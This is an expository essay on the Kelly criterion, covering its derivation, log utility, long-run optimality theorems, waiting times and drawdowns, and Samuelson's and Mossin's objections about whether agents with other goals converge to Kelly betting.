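# The Kelly criterion as a description of behaviour: when growth-maximising betting emerges without being prescribed

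## What is the Kelly criterion, and what would it mean for it to describe behaviour?

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much to stake on a favourable bet when similar bets will follow and the winnings can be staked again. The rule is to stake the share of current wealth that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. John L. Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Gamblers and investors have mostly read it as advice. Edward Thorp, the mathematician who applied it to blackjack and then to investment, insisted in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (1971) that he meant it only as advice.

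But some gamblers, traders or organisms might follow the rule without knowing about it. Those that do might end up with most of the money, or most of the offspring, whatever their reasons. These are claims about what happens, so arguments about what is wise can't settle them. They rest on the same arithmetic as the advice, so the arithmetic comes first.

### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

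Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and a gambler can bet on heads at even money, so a one-dollar stake returns two dollars on heads and nothing on tails. Each dollar staked earns 20 cents on average, so the bet is a good one. The only difficulty is deciding how much to stake.

If the gambler stakes the same fraction f of current wealth on every toss, heads multiplies wealth by 1 + f and tails multiplies it by 1 − f. This is a multiplicative environment, meaning that each gain or loss is a proportion of current wealth, so results compound. In an additive environment, gains and losses are fixed amounts that do not depend on current wealth.

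After N tosses, of which W came up heads and L tails, a starting wealth of V₀ has become

V_N = V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by N gives the growth per toss:

(1/N) ln(V_N / V₀) = (W/N) ln(1 + f) + (L/N) ln(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers the share of heads, W/N, settles towards the probability of heads, p. Growth per toss therefore settles towards

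g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This quantity, the expected change in the logarithm of wealth per bet, is the growth rate. Its derivative is zero where p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which rearranges to

f = 2p − 1.

The second derivative is negative everywhere, so the curve has a single peak. For the 60% coin, the peak is at f = 0.2, which is the Kelly fraction. The bettor stakes a fifth of current wealth on every toss, so the dollar amount rises after a win and falls after a loss. If p is a half or less, the best stake on heads is zero.

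The table shows the growth rate for each of four stakes, and wealth after 100 tosses as a multiple of starting wealth. "Typical" wealth is the result of 60 heads and 40 tails, and "average" wealth is the mean over every possible run of 100 tosses.

| Share staked, f | Growth rate, g | Typical wealth after 100 tosses | Average wealth after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0150 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
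| 0.2 | 0.0201 | 7.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.0025 | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 1 | −∞ | 0 | 83 million |

Staking half the Kelly fraction keeps about three-quarters of the growth. Many gamblers prefer to stake a fixed part of the Kelly fraction like this, which is called fractional Kelly. Staking double the Kelly fraction makes the growth rate slightly negative. Thorp showed that there is always a critical fraction at which growth stops, and that above it wealth tends to zero with probability one. For this coin, the critical fraction is about 39%. A gambler who stakes half his wealth on each toss is above it, so his wealth tends to zero even though the odds favour him on every toss.

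Other odds need one more symbol. If a winning bet earns b dollars of profit per dollar staked, the growth rate becomes p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f). The derivation, which a textbook chapter on gambling, *Against the Odds*, writes out, then gives

f = (bp − (1 − p)) / b.

The numerator is the expected profit per dollar, which gamblers call the edge, and the denominator is the odds. Two bets with the same edge can therefore call for very different stakes. Ben Lynn, in *The Kelly Criterion*, compares the coin with a loaded die that shows a six with probability 0.2, when a bet on six pays 5 to 1. The edge is again 20 cents per dollar, but the Kelly fraction is only 4%, because the bet loses four times in five. At that stake, wealth grows by about 0.38% a round, compared with about 2.03% for the coin.

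### Average wealth and typical wealth

The values in the table's two right-hand columns diverge quickly, and much of the debate over the Kelly criterion is about which column matters.

Each toss multiplies average wealth by 1 + 0.2f. A larger stake always raises that factor, so staking everything gives the highest average. Over ten tosses, that average is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times the starting wealth. All of it comes from the one sequence in which every toss lands heads. That sequence has probability 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6%, and leaves the gambler with 1,024 times his starting wealth, while any other sequence leaves him with nothing.

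The Kelly bettor has a much lower average after ten tosses, 1.04¹⁰ or 1.48 times the starting wealth. The typical result, six heads and four tails, leaves 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or 1.22 times the starting wealth. Ten tosses are few enough that there is still a 37% chance of five heads or fewer, which leaves the Kelly bettor with less than they started with. Over longer runs the typical outcome becomes more sharply defined, because almost every run grows at close to the typical rate. The average moves further and further above the typical outcome, since a few very lucky runs contribute more and more of the total.

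Kelly knew that staking everything maximises expected wealth, but he thought this would be "little comfort" to a gambler who would almost certainly be broke. He also granted that if the game were to stop after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune against ruin. For a game without end, he claimed that a bettor who uses the Kelly fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a bettor using any other fixed fraction and stay ahead. This claim puts no limit on how long that might take.

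### Logarithmic utility

More than two centuries before Kelly, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli (1738) reached the logarithm by a different argument in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He considered single gambles and objected to the custom of valuing them by their average winnings. In his example, a very poor man has a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal probability. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. The ticket is worth different amounts to the two men because the usefulness, or utility, of money is different for each of them.

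He then proposed that the utility of a small gain dx is inversely proportional to the wealth x its owner already has, so that dy = b dx/x for some constant b. Adding up such gains from a starting wealth a gives y = b ln(x/a). This is log utility. Every doubling of wealth adds the same utility, so going from 100 ducats to 200 adds as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

Anyone who values money this way will value a gamble by the geometric mean of the possible final fortunes. In Bernoulli's example, a player with 100 ducats stakes 50 of them on a fair even-money bet. The prospect is worth √(50 × 150), or just under 87 ducats, so the player in effect loses 13 by accepting the bet. The same stake costs a player with 200 ducats only about six. Anyone who risks their entire fortune acts "like a simpleton", however large the prize, because a possible final fortune of zero makes the geometric mean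 zero.

The link with the growth rate takes one line. If current wealth is w, the expected logarithm of wealth after a toss is

p ln[w(1 + f)] + (1 − p) ln[w(1 − f)] = ln w + g(f).

The gambler's choice of f does not affect ln w, so the stake that maximises expected log utility is the one that maximises the growth rate. This holds at every level of wealth and for any number of tosses.

The two men nevertheless meant different things. Bernoulli offered his hypothesis as a fact about human nature, "apt to be valid for many people", and allowed for exceptions such as a rich prisoner who needs precisely 2,000 ducats more to buy his freedom. Kelly denied that his rule depended on how anyone values money. On his account, the logarithm appears because logarithms add up over repeated bets and the law of large numbers applies to sums. In his example, a gambler's wife allows him to bet one dollar a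 week but not to reinvest his winnings. His winnings now add up instead of compounding, so he should put the whole dollar each week on whichever outcome has the highest expected return. With the 60% coin, that earns him 20 cents a week on average, and with probability one he gets ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. The same goal of getting ahead in the long run now calls for different stakes. But if people value extra money less as they grow richer, as Bernoulli supposed, they would still do so when winnings stopped compounding.

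### Kelly's private wire and the horse race

Kelly was writing mainly about information theory rather than gambling. Claude Shannon, who founded the field, had defined a rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, and had proved that suitable coding lets a sender approach that rate with almost no errors. Engineers were also using the rate to judge systems such as radar, where nobody codes anything, and Kelly wanted to know whether it was meaningful there too. One could always rate how bad each possible error is, but those ratings would depend on things outside the channel. Kelly instead looked for a situation that would itself determine the value of information.

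He imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams while bets are still open at even money. If the wire never errs, the gambler stakes everything and doubles his wealth each time. If it errs 40% of the time, his position is that of someone betting on the 60% coin. Measured with logarithms to base two, his highest possible growth rate is

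1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the wire is right. This is Shannon's transmission rate for the channel. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits per game, and a gambler who stakes the Kelly fraction turns precisely that much information into growth.

Kelly then generalised from two outcomes to many, as in a horse race. Let horse s win with probability p_s, let a dollar on it return α_s dollars if it wins, and let the gambler put a share a_s of his wealth on it, spreading all his money over the field. His growth rate is

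Σ p_s log(a_s α_s) = Σ p_s log a_s + Σ p_s log α_s.

His bets affect only the first sum, which is greatest when a_s = p_s. So he bets on each horse in proportion to its probability of winning and ignores the posted odds.

The odds change the size of the gambler's effective bet, even though they don't change how he divides his money. In the horse-race version of the coin bet, he puts 60% of his wealth on heads and 40% on tails. If each side pays two dollars per dollar bet, heads leaves him with 1.2 times his wealth and tails with 0.8 times, the same as if he had staked 20% on heads and kept the rest. If heads instead pays three dollars and tails one and a half, he still divides his money 60–40, but the outcomes become 1.8 and 0.6. This is the same as staking 40% on heads, which is what the general formula gives for odds of 2 to 1.

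The gambler can ignore the odds only if the racetrack takes no cut. Without a cut, he can spread money across all the horses so that he gets it back whichever one wins, which amounts to not betting it. With a cut, he would lose money this way, so he has to hold some cash back and consider the odds. In that case, Kelly found, the best plan may even include bets on some horses with a negative expected return.

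### Four claims about Kelly betting

Writers on the subject move easily between four different propositions:

- People ought to stake the Kelly fraction.
- Individuals do stake as if they had log utility.
- Individuals come to stake that way through experience.
- Those who stake that way end up with most of the wealth, or most of the descendants.

Only the claim about what people ought to do is advice; the rest are descriptive. Thorp distinguished theories that fit observed behaviour, theories that predict it and recipes for reaching a stated goal. He counted his own use of log utility as a recipe, and blamed much of the misunderstanding on people who took it for a description. Whether the recipe is a good one depends on the goal. One objection, raised in *Kelly isn't just about logarithmic utility*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that most arguments from repeated bets assume that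 we care about typical outcomes, and someone who cares about averages can reject that assumption. This is a serious problem for the advice, but much less of one for a claim about who ends up rich, because over a long run a bettor's wealth will almost certainly follow the typical path whether or not anyone cares about it.

Showing that people bet as if they had log utility requires knowing both their stakes and their beliefs. Finding that they stake a constant share of their wealth is not enough. Economists measure dislike of proportional risk by relative risk aversion, γ, which is 0 for indifference to risk and 1 for log utility. Power utility functions have the same γ at every level of wealth, and all the risk-averse ones call for constant shares. On the 60% coin, an agent with γ = 2 stakes about 10%, and so does an agent with log utility who mistakenly believes that heads comes up 55% of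 the time. An observer who sees only a steady 10% stake cannot tell these two agents apart. To distinguish a lasting preference for log wealth from a pursuit of growth, the observer must also watch the same people bet where winnings do not compound.

To show that people learn Kelly betting from experience, a study must follow bettors who start with other stakes, receive no instruction, and move towards the Kelly fraction because of the results they see. Bettors who stake that fraction because they have read Kelly's paper don't count, since they are following a prescription, and neither do bettors who staked it from the start, since they did not learn it from their results.

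Selection, by contrast, does not require anyone to change. Suppose three groups begin with equal wealth and bet on the same tosses of the 60% coin, one staking 10% of its wealth each time, another 20% and another 40%. After 100 tosses with the typical share of heads, the group staking 20% holds 59% of the combined wealth. After 500 it holds 93%. Its members need not have log utility, know the probabilities or have any reason for their stake. Log utility can also occur without selection. If every bettor had log utility and the same beliefs, all would stake the same fraction and wealth shares would never change. Evidence about preferences therefore cannot establish selection, and wealth concentrated among Kelly bettors would not show that people in general bet that way. The relevant evidence for selection is how wealth shifts between strategies over time or, for organisms, how numbers shift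 between lineages that multiply from year to year.

This last idea has become popular. *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that the Kelly criterion gives no philosophical reason why one "should" maximise expected log wealth, and claims only that "agents which do maximize log wealth will be selected for". The economist Robin Hanson makes the claim about markets in *Dreamtime Finance*. He starts from a generalised Kelly rule, under which investors divide their wealth among assets in proportion to each asset's expected share of future payouts, whatever the assets' prices. An investor who expects land to make up 30% of the world's wealth in the distant future puts 30% of their own wealth into land today. Unless the world acts together to block funds that follow such rules and reinvest most of their gains, Hanson writes, "financial prices will eventually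 come to be dominated by such near-Kelly funds".

Hanson does not think this has happened. He thinks a century of large financial markets has been nowhere near long enough, and he points to broad swings in the prices of land and shares that bear little relation to later payouts. His claim is therefore a forecast without a date, and present prices can hardly refute it. Its support has to come from models of how wealth moves between strategies, and the results of those models depend heavily on their assumptions. LeBaron (2010), in *Wealth Dynamics and a Bias Toward Momentum Trading*, warns that a mechanism which selects for rational investors "requires many caveats, and is far from generic". The contest between the three groups of coin bettors was an easy case because they spent none of their winnings, they all faced the same tosses, and the coin kept paying even money however rich the winners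 became.

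## What is proved about Kelly betting in the long run, and how long is that?

Kelly claimed that his bettor would eventually get ahead of anyone staking a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead, with probability one. The proof uses the law of large numbers. Suppose two bettors start with equal wealth and bet on the same tosses of the 60% coin, one staking the full Kelly fraction of 20% and the other staking half Kelly, or 10%. A head multiplies the ratio of their fortunes by 1.2/1.1, and a tail by 0.8/0.9. On a log scale, each head adds 0.0870 to the full Kelly bettor's lead and each tail subtracts 0.1178.

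The lead after n tosses is a sum of n independent terms, each with expected value

0.6 × 0.0870 − 0.4 × 0.1178 = 0.0051.

By the strong law of large numbers, the lead divided by n converges with probability one to 0.0051, the difference between the two growth rates. Because this limit is positive, there is some toss after which the full Kelly bettor is never behind again. Likewise, for any two fixed fractions with different growth rates, the one with the higher rate eventually stays ahead, provided that the bets are independent with the same odds and probabilities and the expected logarithms are finite.

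The argument does not cover rivals who vary their stakes. Growth rates are also a coarse way to compare fortunes. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, point out that a fortune that stays at 1 has the same long-run growth rate as one that reaches e^√n after n bets. After 100 bets, the second fortune is about 22,000 times the first.

### Breiman's theorems

In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman avoided this problem by comparing the fortunes themselves. He assumed that money is infinitely divisible and that the same game, with finitely many outcomes, repeats independently. A rival may base each stake on everything that has happened so far. Breiman proved that, with probability one, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's converges to a finite limit whose expected value is at most one.

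Whether that number is zero depends on how far the rival's expected log growth falls short of the Kelly bettor's on each bet. If these shortfalls add up to infinity, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's tends to zero. If their sum is finite and the rival never risks everything, the ratio settles at a positive value, which may be above one. Finkelstein and Whitley give an extreme example, in which a rival stakes everything on the first toss and then copies the Kelly bettor. With the 60% coin, this rival has a 60% chance of being two-thirds richer than the Kelly bettor for ever. Kelly betting therefore overtakes rivals who keep betting differently, but not necessarily every rival. Thorp calls these rivals' strategies "essentially different" and notes that writers often overlook the qualification.

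Breiman's other long-run result concerns how quickly a bettor reaches a target level of wealth. As the target increases, the average number of extra bets a rival needs approaches the rival's total expected shortfall divided by the Kelly growth rate. Someone who stakes 10% on the first 50 tosses of our coin and 20% afterwards has a total shortfall of about 0.25, so he needs about 13 more tosses than the Kelly bettor to reach a large target. If he always stakes 10%, which is half Kelly, the delay grows with the target. Multiplying his wealth by a thousand takes roughly 460 tosses, compared with 340 at full Kelly. The theorem requires that the possible changes in log wealth are not all whole multiples of a common step, and the 60% coin meets this condition.

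Breiman could not find the fastest strategy for reaching a target close to the bettor's current wealth. He conjectured that the bettor should stake the Kelly fraction until wealth passes some threshold, and then stake only enough for a win to reach the target exactly.

He did solve the problem of a target with a deadline, at least for coin tossing, and proved that as the number of tosses grows, the Kelly bettor's chance of success approaches the best possible, uniformly over all targets. His formulas also show that Kelly betting can do much worse than the best strategy when there are few tosses. Suppose the aim is to at least double one's money in ten tosses of the 60% coin. The best strategy succeeds 73% of the time and Kelly betting only 17%. With 100 tosses the chances are 98% and 76%, and with 1,000 both round to at least 99.9%.

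### Outcomes that depend on the past

Algoet and Cover, in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988), removed the assumption of independence. Before each bet, their investor works out the probabilities given the past and maximises the expected logarithm of wealth under them.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads two times in three after a head and half the time after a tail. It still lands heads 60% of the time overall. A bettor who can back only heads does best by staking a third of current wealth after a head and nothing after a tail, which gives a growth rate of about 0.034. Staking 20% every time gives 0.020, as before.

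Algoet and Cover proved that no rival with the same information can infinitely often be ahead of the Kelly investor by a factor that grows exponentially, however the returns depend on each other or change over time. To show that the investor's wealth grows at a constant rate, they needed the market to be stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistical behaviour does not drift and can be learned from one long history. The investor also has to know the probabilities conditional on the past. This is a large assumption if the theorem is to explain the fortunes of real traders, who have to estimate those probabilities.

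### Beating a rival over a single bet

Some results hold after any number of bets, even one. Consider a rival who stakes a fraction f on a single toss of the 60% coin. The expected ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is

0.6 × (1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4 × (1 − f)/0.8 = (1 + f)/2 + (1 − f)/2 = 1.

Finkelstein and Whitley proved that for independent repeated bets this expected ratio is at most one, for any rival strategy and any number of bets. They assumed only that the returns have finite expectations and that nobody can lose more than they invest. Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, proved that this property identifies the Kelly portfolio, since a portfolio maximises expected log return exactly when no alternative has an expected ratio to it above one. They extended the result to many rounds with dependent returns.

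Finkelstein and Whitley warn against reading this as proof that the Kelly bettor does better on average. In the coin example, the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's equals one for every f, so by that standard all stakes are equally good. But for any fixed stake other than Kelly's, the ratio itself goes to zero with probability one. Its average stays at one because the rival is further and further ahead in increasingly rare runs.

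Bell and Cover also considered a contest, first analysed in their *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment*, in which the only aim is to finish with more money than the opponent. A plain Kelly bettor can easily lose it. On one toss of our coin, a rival who stakes 21% finishes ahead whenever it lands heads, which is 60% of the time. A rival who can gamble beforehand at fair odds can win more often still, by exchanging each dollar for a 99% chance of $1.01 and then copying the Kelly bettor. This rival finishes 1% ahead 99% of the time and loses everything otherwise.

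To prevent this, the Kelly bettor has to be unpredictable too. Before betting, he takes a gamble that multiplies his wealth by a random number U, spread evenly between zero and two. The gamble is fair because U averages one. Let R be what the ratio of the rival's final wealth to his would have been without the gamble. The rival finishes level or ahead only if R is at least U. The probability of this is R/2 if R is below two and one otherwise, so it never exceeds R/2. The rival's overall chance is therefore at most half the expected value of R. Since that expected value is at most one, no rival can finish ahead more than half the time.

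Bell and Cover concluded that there is "no essential conflict between good short-term and long-run performance". This is true of the contests they studied, where the payoff depends on the ratio of two fortunes and both players may randomise, but not of every short-term aim, as the ten-toss target shows. The result also doesn't make an ordinary Kelly bettor, who skips the preliminary gamble, the favourite in a short contest.

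### The waiting time on the 60% coin

Thorp acknowledged that every real series of bets is finite, and that it matters how quickly the chance of being behind shrinks. The central limit theorem gives a good estimate of this rate. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) uses the theorem to describe how log wealth fluctuates around its long-run growth, and the same method works for one bettor's lead over another.

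The full Kelly bettor's lead over the half Kelly bettor grows by 0.0051 a toss on average. The standard deviation of a single toss's contribution is

√(0.6 × 0.4) × (0.0870 + 0.1178) = 0.100,

or about twenty times the average gain. After n tosses the expected lead is 0.0051n, but its standard deviation is 0.100√n. To be 95% confident of being ahead, the expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, so

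n = (1.645 × 0.100 / 0.0051)² ≈ 1,050,

if we keep the unrounded values. After 100 tosses the full Kelly bettor is ahead only about 70% of the time. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 2,100 tosses.

The wait depends heavily on the rival:

| Rival's stake | Kelly bettor's average gain per toss, in log wealth | Standard deviation per toss | Tosses for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0201 | 0.199 | 260 |
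| 0.10 | 0.0051 | 0.100 | 1,050 |
| 0.15 | 0.0013 | 0.051 | 4,200 |
| 0.30 | 0.0054 | 0.105 | 1,020 |
| 0.40 | 0.0226 | 0.216 | 250 |

The wait gets longer as the rival's stake approaches 20%, because near its peak the growth rate hardly changes with the stake. Against a rival staking 18%, the wait is about 26,000 tosses. If wealth moves towards faster-growing strategies, it should move away from gross overbetting quite soon, but bettors just above and just below the Kelly fraction can coexist for a very long time.

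A 20% edge is also very large. In *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* (2011), Ziemba and MacLean approximate a card counter's blackjack by a bet that wins 51% of the time at even money, which has a 2% edge and a Kelly fraction of 2%. By the same calculation, a full Kelly player would need about 108,000 hands to be 95% confident of being ahead of a half Kelly player, roughly a hundred times as many as with the 20% edge.

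How many years this takes depends on how often the bet is repeated. At one toss a day, 1,050 tosses take just under three years, whereas an organism that reproduces once a year would need about 1,050 years. All these figures assume that the odds do not change as the Kelly bettor grows richer, which may not be true in a market.

### Quantiles and averages

Waiting longer raises the Kelly bettor's chance of being ahead, but never to certainty. We can see the remaining risk of being behind by comparing quantiles of wealth. The 5% quantile is the level a bettor falls short of in 5% of runs. In the coin game, the final wealth of both the full Kelly and half Kelly bettors depends only on the number of heads and rises with it, so a given quantile corresponds to the same number of heads for both. The full Kelly bettor is richer if more than 57.5% of the tosses are heads.

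The full Kelly bettor overtakes the half Kelly bettor after about 1,050 tosses at the 5% quantile, about 2,100 at the 1% quantile and about 3,700 at the 0.1% quantile. The full Kelly bettor eventually gets ahead at any quantile we choose, but no number of tosses is enough for every quantile at once, because a run of all tails always leaves the half Kelly bettor richer. A run of all heads always leaves the bettor who stakes everything richest.

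The probability of these runs tends to zero, but they can still dominate an average, as they do for the bettor who stakes everything. His expected wealth grows without bound as the number of bets increases, yet with probability one he eventually meets a tail and loses everything, so the expected value of his limiting wealth is zero. A theorem about what happens with probability one therefore cannot show that Kelly betting gives the highest expected wealth or expected utility after any finite number of bets. The economist Paul Samuelson's objection to Kelly betting starts from this point.

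### Losses along the way, and the price of avoiding them

Even a Kelly bettor who ends up rich can expect large losses first. We can bound the probability of these losses by comparing him with a rival who never bets. The ratio of the rival's wealth to his starts at one and, as we have seen, its expected value never rises. A positive quantity whose expected value never rises has at most a one in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. So the chance that the Kelly bettor ever falls to half his starting wealth is at most a half, and the chance that he ever falls to a tenth is at most a tenth.

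On our coin, the chance that a full Kelly bettor ever falls to half his starting fortune is at least 40%, since a single tail cannot take him far below that level. For a half Kelly bettor, a similar calculation gives 9% to 12%. Falls of this size from an earlier peak are more common. A full Kelly bettor on this coin can expect his fortune to fall to half its previous peak or less after about 25 tosses.

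Ziemba and MacLean make a similar comparison for blackjack, plotting a player's chance of doubling his money before losing half of it. The chance is about two in three at full Kelly and eight in nine at half Kelly, so staking less than Kelly makes the player safer but slows his money's growth. Above the Kelly fraction, both the chance and the growth rate fall as the stake rises.

Dinis, Unterberger and Lacoste (2020), in *Phase transitions in optimal betting strategies*, looked for the bets in Kelly's horse race that give the highest growth rate for a given level of fluctuation. They found that close to the Kelly bets, giving up a little growth greatly reduces fluctuation. For the 60% coin, lowering the stake from 20% to 18% reduces the growth rate by 1% and the standard deviation of log wealth per toss by 10%. Halving the stake to 10% reduces the growth rate by 25% and roughly halves the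 standard deviation.

As the stake shrinks, the bettor gives up more growth for each further reduction in fluctuation. Dinis and colleagues proved that when the racetrack takes no cut, fluctuation cannot fall below a fixed multiple of the growth rate. On our coin, the standard deviation per toss must be at least 4.9 times the growth rate. They also found that the best strategy changes abruptly for a bettor who maximises growth minus some multiple of the standard deviation. On this coin, if the multiple is above about 0.2, the best strategy is not to bet.

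Hakobyan and Lototsky penalise the variance instead, which always leads to some form of fractional Kelly. Their example is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, for which the Kelly fraction is 50%. If a unit of variance counts as much as a unit of growth, the best stake is about 20%. They say this gives up about 30% of the growth and cuts the variance by nearly 90%, but their formulas give 38% and 86%.

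## Do agents with other goals come to bet like Kelly bettors when bets repeat?

Few people who bet or invest set out to maximise a growth rate. They may want a secure retirement, a certain sum by a certain date, or as much money as possible on average. The economist Paul Samuelson argued for more than thirty years that these differences matter however long the betting continues, even though the Kelly bettor almost certainly finishes ahead in the long run. If they stopped mattering, agents with very different goals would all end up staking the Kelly fraction, and we could expect Kelly betting wherever winnings compound.

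### Samuelson's objection

In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, Samuelson (1971) disputed the belief that maximising the geometric mean at every step achieves, or nearly achieves, the highest expected utility of final wealth. He did not dispute the theorems about who finishes ahead, and in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979) he granted that the log maximiser would beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars". But he was betting to suit his own taste for risk, not to finish ahead of someone else. A bettor who ends up slightly richer than another in 99% of runs may end up much poorer in the other 1%, and some people will mind the large shortfall more than they value the frequent small lead.

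He later put the point in letters to William Ziemba, a finance scholar who defends Kelly betting. Ziemba's *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016) describes the three investors in those letters. Tom values wealth by its square root, Dick by its logarithm and Harriet by −1/w, so their relative risk aversion is 0.5, 1 and 2. Each can buy a stock that either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its price, with equal probability. Tom invests all his wealth, Dick half and Harriet two-ninths. If Dick talks Harriet into copying him, a single bet harms her as much as throwing away a tenth of her wealth would. Samuelson said this harm would not wear off if she copied Dick many times over.

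Ziemba concedes most of this. He agrees that Kelly betting maximises expected utility only for people with log utility, and says its defenders never claimed otherwise. Edward Thorp and Robert Whitley had themselves shown in 1972 that different concave utility functions lead to different decisions. Ziemba also agrees that a Kelly bettor can do badly over a long run. In a simulation of 700 favourable bets, each with a 14% edge, the unluckiest of 1,000 Kelly bettors turned $1,000 into $18. Another 166 finished with more than a hundred times their starting wealth, compared with a single half-Kelly bettor. But 130 Kelly bettors failed to finish ahead, compared with 46 half-Kelly bettors. Ziemba and Thorp recommend Kelly betting to people who want growth and can stand the losses, but they do not say that people with other goals will come to bet the same way.

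### Working backwards from the last bet

Samuelson's answer about Harriet rests on a result that Jan Mossin published in 1968. Suppose an agent has power utility, u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and one bet left on a coin that pays even money. If they stake a fraction f of their wealth w, their expected utility is

[w^(1−γ)/(1−γ)] × M(f), where M(f) = p(1 + f)^(1−γ) + (1 − p)(1 − f)^(1−γ).

Wealth appears only in the first factor and the stake only in the second, so the best stake is the same fraction at every level of wealth. If M* is the value of M at that stake, then having wealth w just before the last bet is worth M* times u(w), the original utility function multiplied by a constant. An agent with two bets left therefore stakes the same fraction as an agent with one. The same argument extends to any finite number of bets.

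The best stake is f = (k − 1)/(k + 1), where k = (p/(1 − p))^(1/γ) and p is the probability of heads. This is the even-money case of a formula in Whelan (2023), *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?*. The table applies the formula to the 60% coin, and its last two columns give the certain gain per toss that the agent would find as good as betting.

| γ | Best stake | Value of betting the best stake | Value of betting the Kelly fraction |
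|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 0 |

An agent with γ = 2 is indifferent between staking the Kelly fraction and not betting at all. Over 100 tosses, the agent values betting their own preferred stake as much as a certain 2.8-fold increase in wealth, but still values the Kelly stake no more than not betting. Repeating the bet therefore increases the agent's loss from using the Kelly stake instead of their own, and doesn't move their preferred stake any closer to it.

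The stakes in the table are close to the Kelly fraction divided by γ, a shortcut that many gamblers use. Whelan shows that this shortcut is often a poor approximation. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the Kelly fraction is 80%. An agent with γ = 2 stakes 50%, but the shortcut gives 40%. An agent with γ = 0.5 stakes about 98%, but the shortcut gives 160%, which is impossible because it is more than the agent's whole bankroll.

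Mossin's result requires the bets to be independent. If one toss affects the odds on later ones, an agent with γ other than 1 may change today's stake to prepare for those later bets. Nils Hakansson showed in 1971 that an agent with log utility can still consider one bet at a time.

### From other utility functions to power utility

On LessWrong, SimonM and Abram Demski argued over whether repetition could still partly justify Kelly betting. SimonM held that Kelly betting is about repeated bets and that people pay too much attention to the logarithm, though he accepted that the Kelly bettor maximises log utility. Demski replied that nearly all the good arguments for the rule depend on already having something like log utility.

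Demski concluded that he could find no instrumental convergence to Kelly betting, meaning no general tendency for agents with different final goals to adopt it as a means. He had once supposed that a long series of bets would bring most risk-averse utility functions closer to logarithmic, so that a trader with a fixed retirement date would bet much like a Kelly bettor whatever they wanted the money for. He reasoned that future bets can change what money is worth now. In his example, someone needs $5 for a bus fare and cares about nothing else. Having $2.50 is useless to them until a stranger offers a fair double-or-nothing bet, which makes it worth half a bus ride. He gave up this view when SimonM's essay led him to Mossin, because agents with power utility don't move towards logarithmic utility however many bets they face. He still thought Kelly betting a decent rule of thumb, because other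 evidence suggests that people value money roughly logarithmically.

Repetition can also lead to behaviour other than Kelly betting, as the bus fare example shows. If the stranger offers any number of fair bets of any size, the traveller's best chance of reaching $5 equals the fraction of $5 they already have. The value of their money therefore rises in a straight line up to $5, as it would for someone indifferent to risk.

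Demski left open whether some other class of utility functions might converge, and some do. Hayne Leland, Hakansson, and Gur Huberman and Stephen Ross proved versions of this, called turnpike theorems, in the 1970s and 1980s. The name compares a long investment to a long drive, on which most travellers join the same motorway wherever they are going. The conditions vary, but roughly, the theorems apply when the market grows enough to make an agent's wealth very large, and the agent's relative risk aversion settles at some value γ as that happens. An agent with a distant horizon then invests almost exactly like someone with power utility and the same γ.

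Suppose a bettor has $100 and will inherit another $100, against which he can borrow. He bets on the 60% coin once a year and has log utility over the two sums together. If the inheritance is about to arrive, he stakes 20% of $200, which is 40% of the money he has in hand. If it is 60 years away and savings earn 5% a year, it is worth $5.35 today, so he stakes 20% of $105.35, or about 21% of the money in hand. If he instead had γ = 2 over the combined sum, he would stake 20% of the money in hand in the first case and just under 11% in the second.

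A long horizon therefore removes the effect of the inheritance but not the difference in γ, and only agents whose γ tends to 1 end up at the Kelly fraction. The inheritance loses its effect only because savings grow. If savings earned nothing, the inheritance would keep its full weight and the two bettors would stake 40% and 20% at every horizon. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) explain that such growth leads to high wealth, so only the upper end of the utility function matters. They also study what happens when very low wealth remains possible.

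### Rare runs of heads

Eden and colleagues show that very unusual runs of tosses can matter more to expected utility than all the typical ones together. An agent with a long horizon may therefore choose a stake other than the Kelly fraction. This holds even though the share of heads after a thousand tosses of the 60% coin will almost certainly be close to 60%, and the Kelly fraction is the best stake for that share.

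In their model, the agent picks one stake in advance and keeps to it for T tosses. If a share q of the tosses lands heads, starting wealth grows by a factor of e^(rT), where r is the growth rate g(f) with q in place of p. The probability of a share near q shrinks roughly like e^(−IT), where

I(q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

I is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so any other share of heads becomes exponentially rare. But with power utility, the utility at stake in those runs also changes exponentially with T. Multiplying utility by probability gives a contribution to expected utility of size

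e^([(1−γ)r − I]T).

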